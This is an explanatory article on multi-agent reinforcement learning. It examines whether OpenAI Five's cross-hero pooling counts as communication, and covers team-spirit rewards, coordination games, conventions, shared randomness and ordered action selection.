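The second row of the table suggests why the pool appeared when it did. In June, every copy received the distance from each unit to every hero and which heroes each unit was attacking. By August, it received these facts only for its own hero. The change made the input smaller but also different for each copy, and a pool can restore some of the lost information with little extra computation. This is an inference from the diagrams, but it fits the reason Berner and colleagues later gave.

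In an often-quoted sentence from a post of 25 June 2018, OpenAI (2018) wrote that OpenAI Five "does not contain an explicit communication channel" between the heroes' networks. The post describes the system as of 6 June, the date of the diagram without the pool. Whether the statement also holds for the final system, which has the pool, depends on whether pooling counts as communication.

It is unclear exactly when OpenAI added the pool. The training run that produced the final system began on 30 June 2018, and Berner and colleagues' list of major changes during that run does not include the pool, so it may have been there from the start of the run. Comparing the June and August versions would not isolate the pool's effect, because any improvement could have come from other changes. In the post that released the second diagram, OpenAI (2018) reported six major revisions since 9 June and a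 rise in training compute from 11 to 35 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second).

### Team spirit

OpenAI's own account of the teamwork in June 2018 did not involve shared inputs at all. It credited a setting in the reward, called *team spirit*. OpenAI Five received points for winning, but also for smaller achievements along the way, and many of these went to a single hero. If hero i earns ρᵢ by itself and the average over the five heroes is ρ̄, the reward used for training is

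rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit, a number between 0 and 1. At τ = 0, each hero is rewarded only for what it earns itself. At τ = 1, all five receive the same reward, as in the cooperative model with which this reference began.

Suppose hero 2 holds off the enemy and dies, while hero 1 uses the time to collect 1,000 gold. In Berner and colleagues' scheme, each unit of gold is worth 0.006 points and a death is worth −1. Ignoring other rewards, hero 1 gets 6, hero 2 gets −1 and the other three get 0, so the team average is 1.

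| Team spirit τ | Hero 1 | Hero 2 | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is always 5, and team spirit only changes how the heroes split it. Training discourages hero 2's sacrifice when τ is below 0.5 and encourages it when τ is above 0.5.

A high team spirit also makes it harder for each hero to learn which of its own actions helped, because its reward then depends on what four others did. Berner and colleagues therefore started at 0.3 and raised the value to 1 during training. They tested the effect in small runs that covered early learning, and measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A team spirit of 0 was best for reaching ratings below 125, and 0.5 was best for reaching 150 and 175. The version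 that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to be best late in training, but the small runs stopped too early to show it.

Team spirit gives agents a reason to help each other but no information. In the two-bit game, the agents already share one reward, equivalent to τ = 1, and they still can't score more than 0.5 without seeing each other's bits. Team spirit can therefore explain the teamwork in Dota 2 only because the game gives the agents the information they need.

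Irpan (2018), a researcher who commented on the June version in a blog post, reasoned the same way. He had expected the agents to need at least a record of each other's actions at every step, and was surprised that a single number in the reward seemed to be enough. Then he noticed that a copy could reconstruct those actions from the shared inputs. If a teammate has just lost mana, the resource used to cast spells, and one of its abilities has become unavailable, it must have used that ability. The final system's pool could have supplied the record of actions, since the previous action is one of the inputs that differ between heroes, but by Irpan's argument the copies could already do without it.

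### The matches

The June version already played well as a team, although its diagram shows no pool across heroes. It beat a team that included Blitz, a professional Dota commentator, who said that the "teamwork aspect of the bot was just overwhelming". Shared vision, shared weights and team spirit were evidently enough to produce teamwork that impressed an expert.

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both its games against top players at the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. Between October 2018 and February 2019, OpenAI Five won all ten of its recorded practice games against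 professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

The diagram of 6 August already includes the pool, so the pool can't explain why the system lost in August and won in April. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute. OpenAI also changed the network, doubling the size of the LSTM three days after the championship defeats.

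From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. It faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. But these wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins. Many people quit when they were losing, or before the start if they disliked the selection of heroes, and a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

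None of these games tested the pool, because OpenAI Five never played them without it. Testing it would require an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one component, train again and compare the results. Berner and colleagues report no ablation of the pool. They also did not ablate the inputs that differ between heroes, and they write that the system may not need those inputs at all. If so, the pool is unnecessary, at least for the purpose they gave it. Each full training run was so expensive that they settled many details, including some large ones, by habit or after brief trials.

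The pool's presence in the final network is weak evidence that it helped, because other parts stayed that did not help. At one point the agents habitually moved as a group of five, so OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes during training and penalised them for leaving. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) lists lane assignments among the ways in which OpenAI Five dealt with problems of collaboration, but Berner and colleagues found in an ablation that the assignments brought little benefit. The network also contained 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. Setting them to zero improved the network, which then won about 55% of games against the unaltered version.

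OpenAI could have tested the pool as it tested team spirit, in short, smaller-scale training runs. In those tests, runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so comparing one run with the pool to one without it would have detected only a large benefit.

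## Whether pooling counts as communication

Whether OpenAI's statement that its heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel also fits the version with the cross-hero pool depends on what "communication" means. The broader claim, that agents with pooled inputs coordinate without communicating, rests on four premises:

1. The agents' actions fit together better with the pool than they would without it.
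2. Each policy receives the pooled vector as an input, just as it receives its agent's own observation.
3. No agent has an action that sends a message.
4. Agents communicate only if one of them chooses to send a message.

Experiments can test whether the pool helps. There is good evidence that it does in CommNet. In the traffic simulation of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, cars that could see nothing around them still avoided all collisions in 90% of runs. There is no such test for OpenAI Five. Neither system's design includes a message action. The network computes with the pooled vector as it does with any other input, but unlike an agent's own camera, the pool stops working when the agent's teammates are switched off. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, which is a definition.

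### A wide and a narrow sense

Agents communicate in a wide sense whenever one of them receives information from another that it lacked while they act. They communicate in a narrow sense only when one agent chooses a message in order to influence another. If a pool gives an agent any new information, the claim that the agents do not communicate is false in the wide sense but can still be true in the narrow one.

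The words "while they act" exclude parameter sharing from the wide sense of communication, because shared weights carry nothing that the agents observe while acting. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a still wider sense, in which even parameter sharing could be treated as a form of communication.

The two-bit game is a simple test of the wide sense of communication. If each agent can see only its own bit, a team that averages more than 0.5 must be passing information between agents. Max-pooling the raw bits allows an average of 0.75 and passes each agent half a bit on average, because only an agent that holds a 0 learns its partner's bit. Mean-pooling allows an average of 1 because each agent always learns its partner's bit.

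In larger systems it is harder to tell whether information gets through and has an effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that another agent behaves differently because of a message. They trained agents on small games with a message channel and found positive signalling without positive listening. The messages predicted the sender's next action but did not affect the other agent.

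Pooled features are computed from observations, so they almost always meet the signalling condition, but the listening condition still needs checking. To check it, one can change the pooled vector in a trained team and see whether the actions change. Comparing the team with a second one trained without the pool is not enough, because a channel's extra capacity may help agents learn even if they never use it to communicate, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

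### Five cases

| Case | Wide sense | Narrow sense | Needs a link between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents read the same public state | No | No | No |
| An agent infers a teammate's action from a change in that state | Yes, unless the action was predictable | No | No |
| A pool combines private observations | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pool combines learned features | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| An agent acts in order to signal | Yes | Yes | No |

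When all agents read the same public state, no agent has anything to tell the others. But what counts as public depends on where an agent's own senses end. Dota 2's shared vision gives every sighting to all five players at once, so no player has it first. Five robots with a common map would have to send each other what their cameras recorded, so the same input would involve communication in the wide sense.

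According to the 2018 blog post, a hero's falling mana gives away the spell it has just cast, so copies can infer actions from public information. The input list that Berner and colleagues published for the final system supports this. It also shows that the inference is easier than the post suggested, because every copy receives each visible hero's current animation and a flag for whether it is using an ability. If a hero is teleporting, the copies also receive its destination.

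In some systems the inference is a subtraction. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a leader and a follower who jointly steer a system whose state x both can see. With a single number as the state, the next state is

x′ = ax + b₁v + b₂q + w,

where v is the leader's input, q is the follower's and w is random noise. The follower knows everything except v and w, so it can compute x′ − ax − b₂q, which equals b₁v + w. If a, b₁ and b₂ are all 1, and the state goes from 10 to 13 while the follower pushes by 1, the leader must have pushed by about 2.

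Such an inference gives the follower new information only if the follower could not have predicted v. It can fully predict a teammate that acts by a known, deterministic rule based only on public information. OpenAI Five's copies sampled their actions from a probability distribution, so seeing what a teammate had just done always gave a copy new information.

The mana argument therefore shows that heroes can respond to each other without messages when the state reveals what they need, but not that cooperation never needs messages. An agent can infer another's action only after it has happened, and only if it changes something the agent can observe. In the two-bit game, both agents answer at once, so the game is over before either could observe the other's answer.

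Pooling private observations is the clearest case of communication in the wide sense but not in the narrow sense. In the two-bit game with a mean pool, b₂ reaches agent 1 through a fixed calculation, so agent 2 cannot withhold it or send anything else.

### Learned features

CommNet is harder to classify because it only partly fits the usual case of choosing a message, in which the sender could have sent something else in the same situation and picked this message for its likely effect on the receiver. A CommNet agent could not have sent anything else, because its observation determines its features. But training adjusts those features according to how they affect its teammates' actions, so they are shaped to influence others.

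Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built one system of each kind. In the first, RIAL, an agent estimates the value of each possible message and usually sends the best one, just as it picks its other actions, so it communicates in the narrow sense. In the second, DIAL, an agent's network outputs a number that goes straight into the teammate's network during training, and the error in the teammate's decision flows back to correct the sender. When the trained agents act, each sends 1 if its number is positive and 0 otherwise, without comparing the values of the two messages.

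Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a version of CommNet in which agents sample a symbol to send. In the traffic simulation, this version failed in 15.8% of runs with feedforward modules and 8.4% with LSTMs, compared with 2.2% and 1.6% for standard CommNet. With LSTMs, sending symbols was barely better than sharing nothing, which failed in 9.4% of runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using symbols, because the symbol version also combined its inputs differently. Each agent received a record of which symbols its teammates had sent, but not how many had sent each one. This record is a max pool over zeros and ones, so pooling can also carry chosen messages. Whether a pooled system communicates in the narrow sense depends on how the agents produce the pool's inputs.

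The claim "without communicating" is true of CommNet only if communication requires choosing between alternatives at the moment of sending. That seems a weak basis for the claim. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call what CommNet does communication, and OpenAI Five's pool belongs in the same category because it comes after a learned layer.

### Signalling through actions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or use one of a small supply of tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore convey more than a hint literally states by relying on teammates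 to infer why they gave it.

In a move called the finesse, a player uses one token to tell a teammate that one of their cards is a 2. The card is red and no red 1 has been played yet, but the teammate will probably take it for the white 2, which is playable. A third player, whose turn comes in between, sees the coming mistake and infers that the hint makes sense only if they hold the red 1 themselves. They play it, which makes the red 2 playable, so the one token gets two cards onto the table.

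This is communication in the narrow sense, though its only channel is the game itself. Some researchers use the word in the opposite way. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) bases its labels on whether a dedicated channel exists. It labels a team that signals only through its ordinary actions as having "no communication", and one that automatically sends every observation at no cost as having "free communication".

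Signalling through actions can reduce immediate reward, because the same action must both convey information and earn reward. Suppose the two-bit game lasts two rounds with the same bits, and after the first round each agent sees what the other named. If both agents name their own bit in the first round, they win it only when the bits are 00, so they average 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they could have had. But each agent then knows both bits, so they always win the second round. Their average total is 1.25, compared with 1 for a team that never signals and 2 for a team with a mean pool.

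Chen and Gündüz's leader faces the same trade-off. Only the leader knows the target, the state the system should end up in. If it steered as well as it could, its input would already reveal something about the target, because the best input contains a term that depends on the target. That would be communication only in the wide sense. Chen and Gündüz replace that term with one that both agents can compute, and have the leader add a deliberate signal to its input. A stronger signal informs the follower faster but disturbs the steering more. In their simulations, the total cost came close to the lower bound for agents that can communicate directly.

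They also give both agents the decoding rule in advance. Agents that have to learn one must also tell deliberate signals apart from ordinary changes in the environment, a difficulty that the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

### One large network or several agents

Lazaridou and Baroni raise a different objection to systems like CommNet and DIAL. A continuous vector that connects two networks is mathematically just another layer in a larger network containing both. Each agent gains access to the other's internal state, and the multi-agent system becomes "a single large network". In their view, only a bottleneck of discrete symbols makes a simulation genuinely multi-agent, because training errors can't pass straight through it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues partly agree, writing that when all agents receive the same reward, it makes no difference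 whether one regards the controllers as separate or as pieces of one larger model.

If agents that pool their inputs are really parts of one network, they don't communicate, for the same reason that the two halves of a network don't, and it is wrong to call them agents. But this argument is mainly about training. DIAL's agents are trained as one network but act separately. Pooling raw observations passes no training errors from one agent's network to another's, yet it may give each agent more information than a learned vector would. Discrete symbols don't by themselves limit how much information agents can send. CommNet's hidden state in the traffic simulation had 50 entries, and a discrete message of 400 bits could encode each entry with 8 bits of precision.

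"Access to internal states" is also a matter of degree. In CommNet, a car among ten receives the mean of the other nine cars' hidden states, from which it generally cannot recover any single one. OpenAI Five's copies share a quarter of one layer but not their memories. In both systems, each agent samples its own action without access to the actions its teammates are sampling at that moment. It makes sense to speak of several agents as long as these differences affect what the team can do, and the differences disappear only when every agent has all the information.

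### Free and complete communication

Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, that sending them carries no penalty, and that an agent can send its whole observation. Under these assumptions, they prove that no rule for sending messages does better than sending everything. A team that shares everything can imitate a team that uses any other rule, such as reporting only emergencies. Each agent can work out from the shared observations which messages that rule would have produced, and act as if it had received only those.

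After full sharing, all agents have the same history, so the team's problem is identical to that of one agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. Planning is also easier. In the two-bit game, a team that knows both bits can decide what to do at 10 without considering what it does at 11. With separate observations it can't, because agent 1 has to give the same answer in both cases. When the combined observations reveal the whole state, as they do here, free communication makes the planning problem solvable in time polynomial in the number of states. Without communication, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time.

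A pool inside a simulator is free in this sense, but it is often incomplete. The imitation argument still applies, so a team with a free pool can do no better than one that shares everything and no worse than one that shares nothing. Max-pooling the raw bits gives 0.75, halfway between these two limits.

However, the problem no longer reduces to one with a single agent. If the bits are 0 and 1, agent 1 holds the 0, receives a pooled 1 and is sure that the answer is 1. Agent 2 holds the 1, receives the same pooled 1 and cannot tell what the answer is, whereas a single agent could not be both sure and unsure. The problem is now a Dec-POMDP in which each agent observes its own bit and the pooled value. In general, such problems are as hard as those without a pool, because they include the case where the pool always outputs zero.

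Incomplete sharing can be enough for a task. If three agents each hold one bit and the correct answer is the exclusive-or of those bits, the agents can score perfectly with a pool that outputs only that answer, though none of them can tell which of its teammates hold a 1.

Pynadath and Tambe's theorem also explains why pooled systems can do without chosen messages. Agents that can share everything without penalty gain nothing by choosing what to send. If messages carry a penalty, agents have to decide which ones are worth sending, and the planning problem is in general as hard as it is without communication. Agents therefore need communication in the narrow sense mostly when their ability to share information is limited.

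### The link behind the pool

The wide sense of communication is the one that matters to someone building the system. In that sense, the final version of OpenAI Five had a communication channel between its heroes' networks, because each copy of the network needed values from the other four before it could act. Nobody designed a language for the heroes, and the copies may have used the channel little, but OpenAI's statement from June 2018 no longer applies.

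On OpenAI's own hardware the pooling was hardly noticeable, since taking a maximum over five vectors requires very little computation. If the five copies ran on five separate machines, they would have to send the values over a network. The August 2018 version pooled 512 values per hero. At 4 bytes per value and 7.5 decisions a second, each machine would have to send about 15 kilobytes a second. That is a small amount of data, but each set of values would have to arrive within the 133 milliseconds between decisions.

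Robots in the field may not have such a link. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, list limited bandwidth and noise as major obstacles, and they count as communication any encoding that agents broadcast while they act. They call the resulting policies decentralised, although each takes teammates' messages as input and so depends on the link.

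Signalling through actions can be useful even when controllers have a direct link, if that link is limited. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, a famous control problem from 1968, two controllers can communicate only through the system they control. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) reports an objection from the control theorist John Doyle, who argued that the problem might be artificially hard because in practice engineers could often just connect the controllers. This is a good argument if the connection is fast and reliable. But in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai (2010) added a channel of limited capacity to the problem and found a strategy that combines it with signalling through the system. Their strategy can outperform the best previously known strategies by an arbitrarily large factor.

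## Why shared information does not guarantee matching actions

When agents share every observation, they face the same problem as a single agent choosing all the actions. But if two joint actions are equally good, a single agent can choose either, while separate agents must all choose the same one. More observations won't help them do so, because both joint actions are equally good given everything there is to observe.

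In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) studied this problem in teams with a common reward. A *convention* is a rule that selects one of the tied joint actions. The designers can impose a convention, or the agents can learn one. For example, the designers might number the agents, list all joint actions in a fixed order and have every agent do its part of the first optimal one. A convention can be local, so a team can resolve a tie in one state without reconsidering the others. A central planner that computes the whole policy resolves the ties itself. Amato points out that agents that learn separately need extra coordination to arrive at the same policy.

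Ties also make it harder to value a situation, a problem that Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* addresses. Suppose a team can take a safe reward of 0.7 or enter a room where it earns 1 if its two members coordinate. With a convention, entering is worth 1. If the agents choose at random and match half the time, entering is worth 0.5, so the team should take the safe reward. Boutilier adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. For example, if the agents choose at random until they first match and then repeat those choices, the added state records whether they have matched yet.

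### The two-door game

Two agents each pick door A or door B at the same time, and the team scores 1 if they pick different doors. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "XOR game". Unlike in the two-bit game, neither agent has information that the other lacks, so the only difficulty is agreeing on one of two equally good splits.

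Suppose the agents run one shared policy on the same input, with no identity label. Each then picks door A with the same probability p, and the team succeeds with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The success rate peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and is 0 when p is 0 or 1, so a deterministic policy always fails. With n agents and n doors, the highest possible success rate is n!/nⁿ, which is 0.22 for three agents and 0.002 for eight. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the loss from sharing weights grows exponentially with the number of agents.

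If each agent also receives an identity label as input, the same network can send agent 1 to door A and agent 2 to door B, which scores 1. OpenAI Five's hero embedding can serve as such a label. A centralised critic can't replace the label because it doesn't change the policies' inputs.

Giving the agents separate weights also works. If agents 1 and 2 pick door A with probabilities p and q, the team's average score is p + q − 2pq, which changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p rises. When q is 0.4, the rate is 0.2, so training moves agent 1 towards door A. Once p passes 0.5, training moves agent 2 towards door B. Small chance differences early in training therefore grow into a split between the doors, and Fu and colleagues prove that policy-gradient learning with separate policies can reach an optimal split.

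The same pattern appeared in a game where two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and one has to step aside. A shared policy without labels scored −0.64 on average, while a shared policy with labels and policies with separate weights both reached the optimum of −0.48.

They also tested labels in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. The labels raised the median win rate on nine of ten maps. On the map where five marines fight six, it rose from 35.3% to 89.1%. Separate weights reached only 44.4% there, probably because each network had less experience to learn from. Units in different positions already receive different inputs, so exact ties should be rare, and the labels probably helped in other ways too.

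### An opponent who exploits a fixed split

In a variant of this game, an opponent guesses which agent took door A. The team scores 1 only if the agents take different doors and the opponent guesses wrong. The opponent knows the agents' policies but not the outcomes of any random draws.

A fixed split now scores 0, because the opponent always guesses it. If the agents randomise independently, the two possible splits have probabilities p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. The opponent guesses the more likely split, so the team's score is the smaller of the two probabilities. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one can't exceed 1/4.

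The agents do better with a shared random bit. When the bit is 0, agent 1 takes door A and agent 2 takes door B, and when it is 1, they swap doors.

| Policy | Chance of a split | Score against the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 1 | 0 |
| Independent fair coins | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shared random bit | 1 | 0.5 |

No team can score more than 0.5, because the probabilities of the two splits add up to at most 1.

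Independent draws can't produce this random but matched choice. To avoid meeting at door A, the agents need pq = 0, so one of them never picks A. But then one of the two splits never happens, and the opponent can guess the other. This is a limit of every *factorised policy*, in which each agent draws its action independently given its input. A shared random bit z gets round the limit by becoming part of that input:

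π(a₁, a₂) = Σ_z P(z) π₁(a₁ | z) π₂(a₂ | z).

The agents still draw independently once they have z, but to anyone who doesn't know z, their actions are correlated.

When there is no opponent, labelled agents that share all information can use a factorised policy, in which each agent selects its action independently given that information, without reducing the best return they can achieve. This is because at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. Shared randomness matters when acting predictably would lower the team's return.

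The agents can share random bits without a link by loading the same secret list in advance and using one bit per step, provided their step counters stay synchronised.

Agents without labels can break ties by each drawing a random number and broadcasting it. The agent with the higher number takes door A. A max pool is enough for this if each agent also receives its own number, since it can then check whether that number equals the maximum. With ten-bit numbers, two agents draw the same number about once in a thousand tries.

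Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) build this idea into an attention network in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. Every agent draws a new number at each step and ignores the features of teammates with lower numbers, so the same weights produce different actions. The network scored 1 in the two-door game and in a version with three agents and three doors. Several standard methods scored 0.5 with two agents when they sampled their actions, and 0 when they always took the most likely action. An identity label would also have solved the game, so this comparison doesn't show that randomness beats labels. Patil and colleagues use "necessary" to mean necessary for identical agents without labels.

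The random ranking was also harder to learn in larger groups, and training failed with five agents. A network trained with two agents and three doors scored 0 when a third agent joined, which is worse than random choice. In a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, the method won 49.7% of games on a larger map without retraining, compared with 0% when the researchers removed the ranking. On the original map, though, the ranking lowered the win rate from 100% to 83.2%.

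Patil and colleagues suggest that their method tolerates communication delays, but they also list as a limitation that the numbers must arrive within a single step. The limitation is more convincing, because an agent that misses a teammate's number may rank itself first when it is second.

### Choosing actions in order

Another way to produce matched choices is for the agents to choose one after another, each knowing what earlier agents have chosen. The team's policy is then

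π(**a** | **o**) = π₁(a₁ | **o**) × π₂(a₂ | **o**, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | **o**, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where **o** contains all the agents' observations. By the chain rule of probability, this form can represent any joint policy. In the two-door game, agent 1 tosses a coin and agent 2 takes the other door, which scores 1, or 0.5 against the opponent.

Fu and colleagues trained four agents to choose among four doors. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 send every agent to a different door. The ordered policy learned to use all 24, while independent policies settled on one. In a StarCraft battle, two marines with an ordered policy took turns shooting at an enemy that always moved towards its latest attacker, so it went back and forth between them until it died. Independent policies never found this strategy in the experiments. However, ordered policies learned more slowly in games with many agents.

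Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, applied ordered choice in the Multi-Agent Transformer, or MAT. It borrows its structure from machine translation, with observations in place of the source text and actions in place of the translation:

1. An encoder takes in all the agents' observations and uses self-attention to produce one vector per agent, which also reflects its teammates' situations.
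2. A decoder receives these vectors and a start symbol, and outputs probabilities for the first agent's action.
3. MAT samples that action and feeds it back into the decoder, which then outputs probabilities for the second agent.
4. This repeats until every agent has an action.

During training, the actions are already recorded, so the decoder can process all the agents at once. A mask hides each agent's own action and those of later agents.

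Wen and colleagues justify the design with a theorem that agents' *advantages* add up to the advantage of their joint action. An agent's advantage is the change in the team's expected reward when the agent makes its choice, given the choices before it. In the two-door game with fair coins, the expected score starts at 0.5, stays at 0.5 after agent 1 picks door A, and rises to 1 when agent 2 picks door B. The advantages are 0 and 0.5, and their sum, 0.5, is the joint action's gain over the average.

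Choosing in order also reduces the number of options to consider. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but only 50 options if they choose one at a time. Wen and colleagues also claim that MAT's training is guaranteed never to make the team worse. Amato objects that they did not prove this. The guarantee requires each agent to learn from its own part of the advantage, under its predecessors' updated policies, and MAT does neither.

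MAT won more often than MAT-Dec, a variant without ordered choice, on ten of 15 StarCraft maps, and both won every game on the other five. On one of the hardest maps, MAT won 96.5% of games and MAT-Dec won 85.3%. But according to Amato, MAT-Dec also limits each policy to its own agent's observation, so the difference can't be attributed to ordering alone. The two-door game is a better test of ordering because there is nothing to observe. MAT scored 1 on that game in experiments by Patil and colleagues.

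Ordered choice requires every agent's observation and the earlier agents' actions to arrive within the same step. The agents also need an order, and Patil and colleagues argue that for identical agents, agreeing on who goes first is the same tie-breaking problem again. Their argument holds for agents without labels, but machines with serial numbers already have an order.

### Using teammates' probabilities instead of their actions

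*ACPO* arranges the agents in a chain. Each agent computes the action probabilities of the agents before it instead of receiving their chosen actions. With full information, it can compute these exactly by running copies of their policies on the shared state. If the agents share weights, it runs its own network with their labels. All the agents then act at the same time.

Agents can avoid sending their actions if each one predicts its predecessors' actions, but every agent then needs the full state and its predecessors' policies. The computation also grows with the square of the team's size. With 12 agents, these predictions take 66 network evaluations per step, in addition to the agents' own. Agents that see only part of the state have to estimate the action probabilities from their own histories, using an extra network trained on the true values.

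In the two-door game, if agent 1 always picks door A, agent 2 can work this out and pick B. If agent 1 tosses a coin, agent 2 knows only that agent 1 is equally likely to pick either door. The team's policy is still factorised, so it can't score more than 0.25 against the opponent.

The chain is more useful in training, where it can help a team escape a poor equilibrium. In one example, two agents each choose A, B or C. The team earns 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C, but loses 20 if their choices differ.

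The best joint action is for both agents to choose C. But if agent 2 chooses A 60% of the time and splits the rest equally between B and C, agent 1 earns −5 on average with A, −14 with B and −12 with C, so it moves towards A. Agent 2 does the same, and they both settle on A, earning 5. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. From a 60% start, the agents reached this result whether they updated at the same time or took turns.

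In the chained version, agent 2 learns a response to each policy that agent 1 might adopt. If agent 1 always chose C, agent 2 would choose C too. Once agent 2 has learned this, agent 1 values C at 20 and switches to it. The paper proves that the procedure reaches the best joint policy when the agents see the full state and use exact tables of values. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

With neural networks, the method delivered more items than MAPPO and two methods with alternating updates in every simulated warehouse task. The gap was widest with 8 and 12 robots. In StarCraft, it scored higher than QMIX, which combines separate value estimates for the agents, on three maps and lower on two, but all five differences were within the margin of error. In an ablation that gave the policies the predicted probabilities but removed the chained calculation of advantages, performance stayed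 close to MAPPO's. The extra input therefore contributed little, and most of the gain came from the training signal.

### Common knowledge and the notional coordinator

A convention works only if the agents can count on each other to follow it. If agent 2 knows the rule "agent 1 takes door A" but suspects that agent 1 does not know it, agent 2 has no good reason to choose door B. The rule should be *common knowledge*, meaning that every agent knows it, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on. Agents trained together can usually assume this, but agents trained separately may follow different conventions.

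Agents often have some information in common and some that is private. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, handle this mixture with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator receives only the common information C. It can't choose actions directly, because the right action may depend on private information. Instead, it gives each agent i a rule Γᵢ, called a prescription, which turns the agent's private information Yᵢ into an action:

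(Γ₁, …, Γₙ) = d(C), and then aᵢ = Γᵢ(Yᵢ).

The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because every agent has C and knows the function d, so each can work out its own prescription. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any policy of the original team corresponds to a coordinator's policy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. Finding the best team policy therefore becomes a problem with a single decision-maker.

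Agents with a pooled vector fit this scheme if they all receive the same one, because the vector is then common information and their own observations are private. In the two-bit game with a max pool over the raw bits, the coordinator receives the pooled value and each agent keeps its own bit.

| Pooled value | Probability | Possible bits | Best prescriptions | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
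| 0 | 1/4 | 00 | Both name 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 01, 10 or 11 | Both name 1 | 2/3 |

The average is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75, the best score for this pool.

The coordinator also shortens the search. An agent with its own bit and a binary pooled value has four possible inputs and therefore 16 deterministic rules, so the team has 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can treat the two pooled values separately. For each value, an agent has only four rules for its own bit, so the team has 16 pairs per value and 32 in total.

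The saving is larger when agents have less private information. An agent with ten private bits has 1,024 possible private inputs, so if it has two actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible prescriptions (rules that map each private input to an action) for each value of the common information. If all information is common, each prescription is a single action. The coordinator then picks a joint action, and the rule it uses to break ties serves as the team's convention.

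In a task with many steps, the coordinator keeps a *belief*, a probability for every combination of the world's state and the agents' private information, and updates it whenever new common information arrives. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the agents can act optimally using only the current belief and their private information, without the full record of what they have shared. But the belief depends on all the common information so far, so a policy that receives only the latest pooled vector and has no memory generally can't compute it.

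### When copies of the vector differ or arrive late

The coordinator chooses a set of prescriptions that work together. If two agents have different copies of the pooled vector, each computes its prescription from a different set, and the combination may be one that no coordinator would choose.

Suppose the agents in the two-door game use a pooled bit to decide who takes which door. If agent 2's copy is wrong 10% of the time, they collide 10% of the time. If the bit is drawn at random each step and agent 2 always receives the previous step's bit, they collide half the time. They would never collide if they ignored the pool and each kept to a different door. Against the opponent, the team scores 0.45 with the 10% error rate and 0.25 with the outdated bit, so the outdated bit is no better here than independent coin tosses.

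A delay is much less harmful if it is fixed and all the agents allow for it. If both agents use the previous step's bit, their actions match again. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists versions of the common-information approach for delayed and periodic sharing. With a delay of s steps, the most recent s steps of data count as private and everything older as common. But in the two-bit game, a delay would make sharing useless, because each agent needs its partner's bit before it answers.

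Unpredictable losses are worse, because an agent that has received the vector doesn't know whether its teammate has too. The teammate can send a confirmation, but that may also get lost, so the teammate can't be sure the agent received it. Further confirmations can get lost too, so no finite number of them creates common knowledge.

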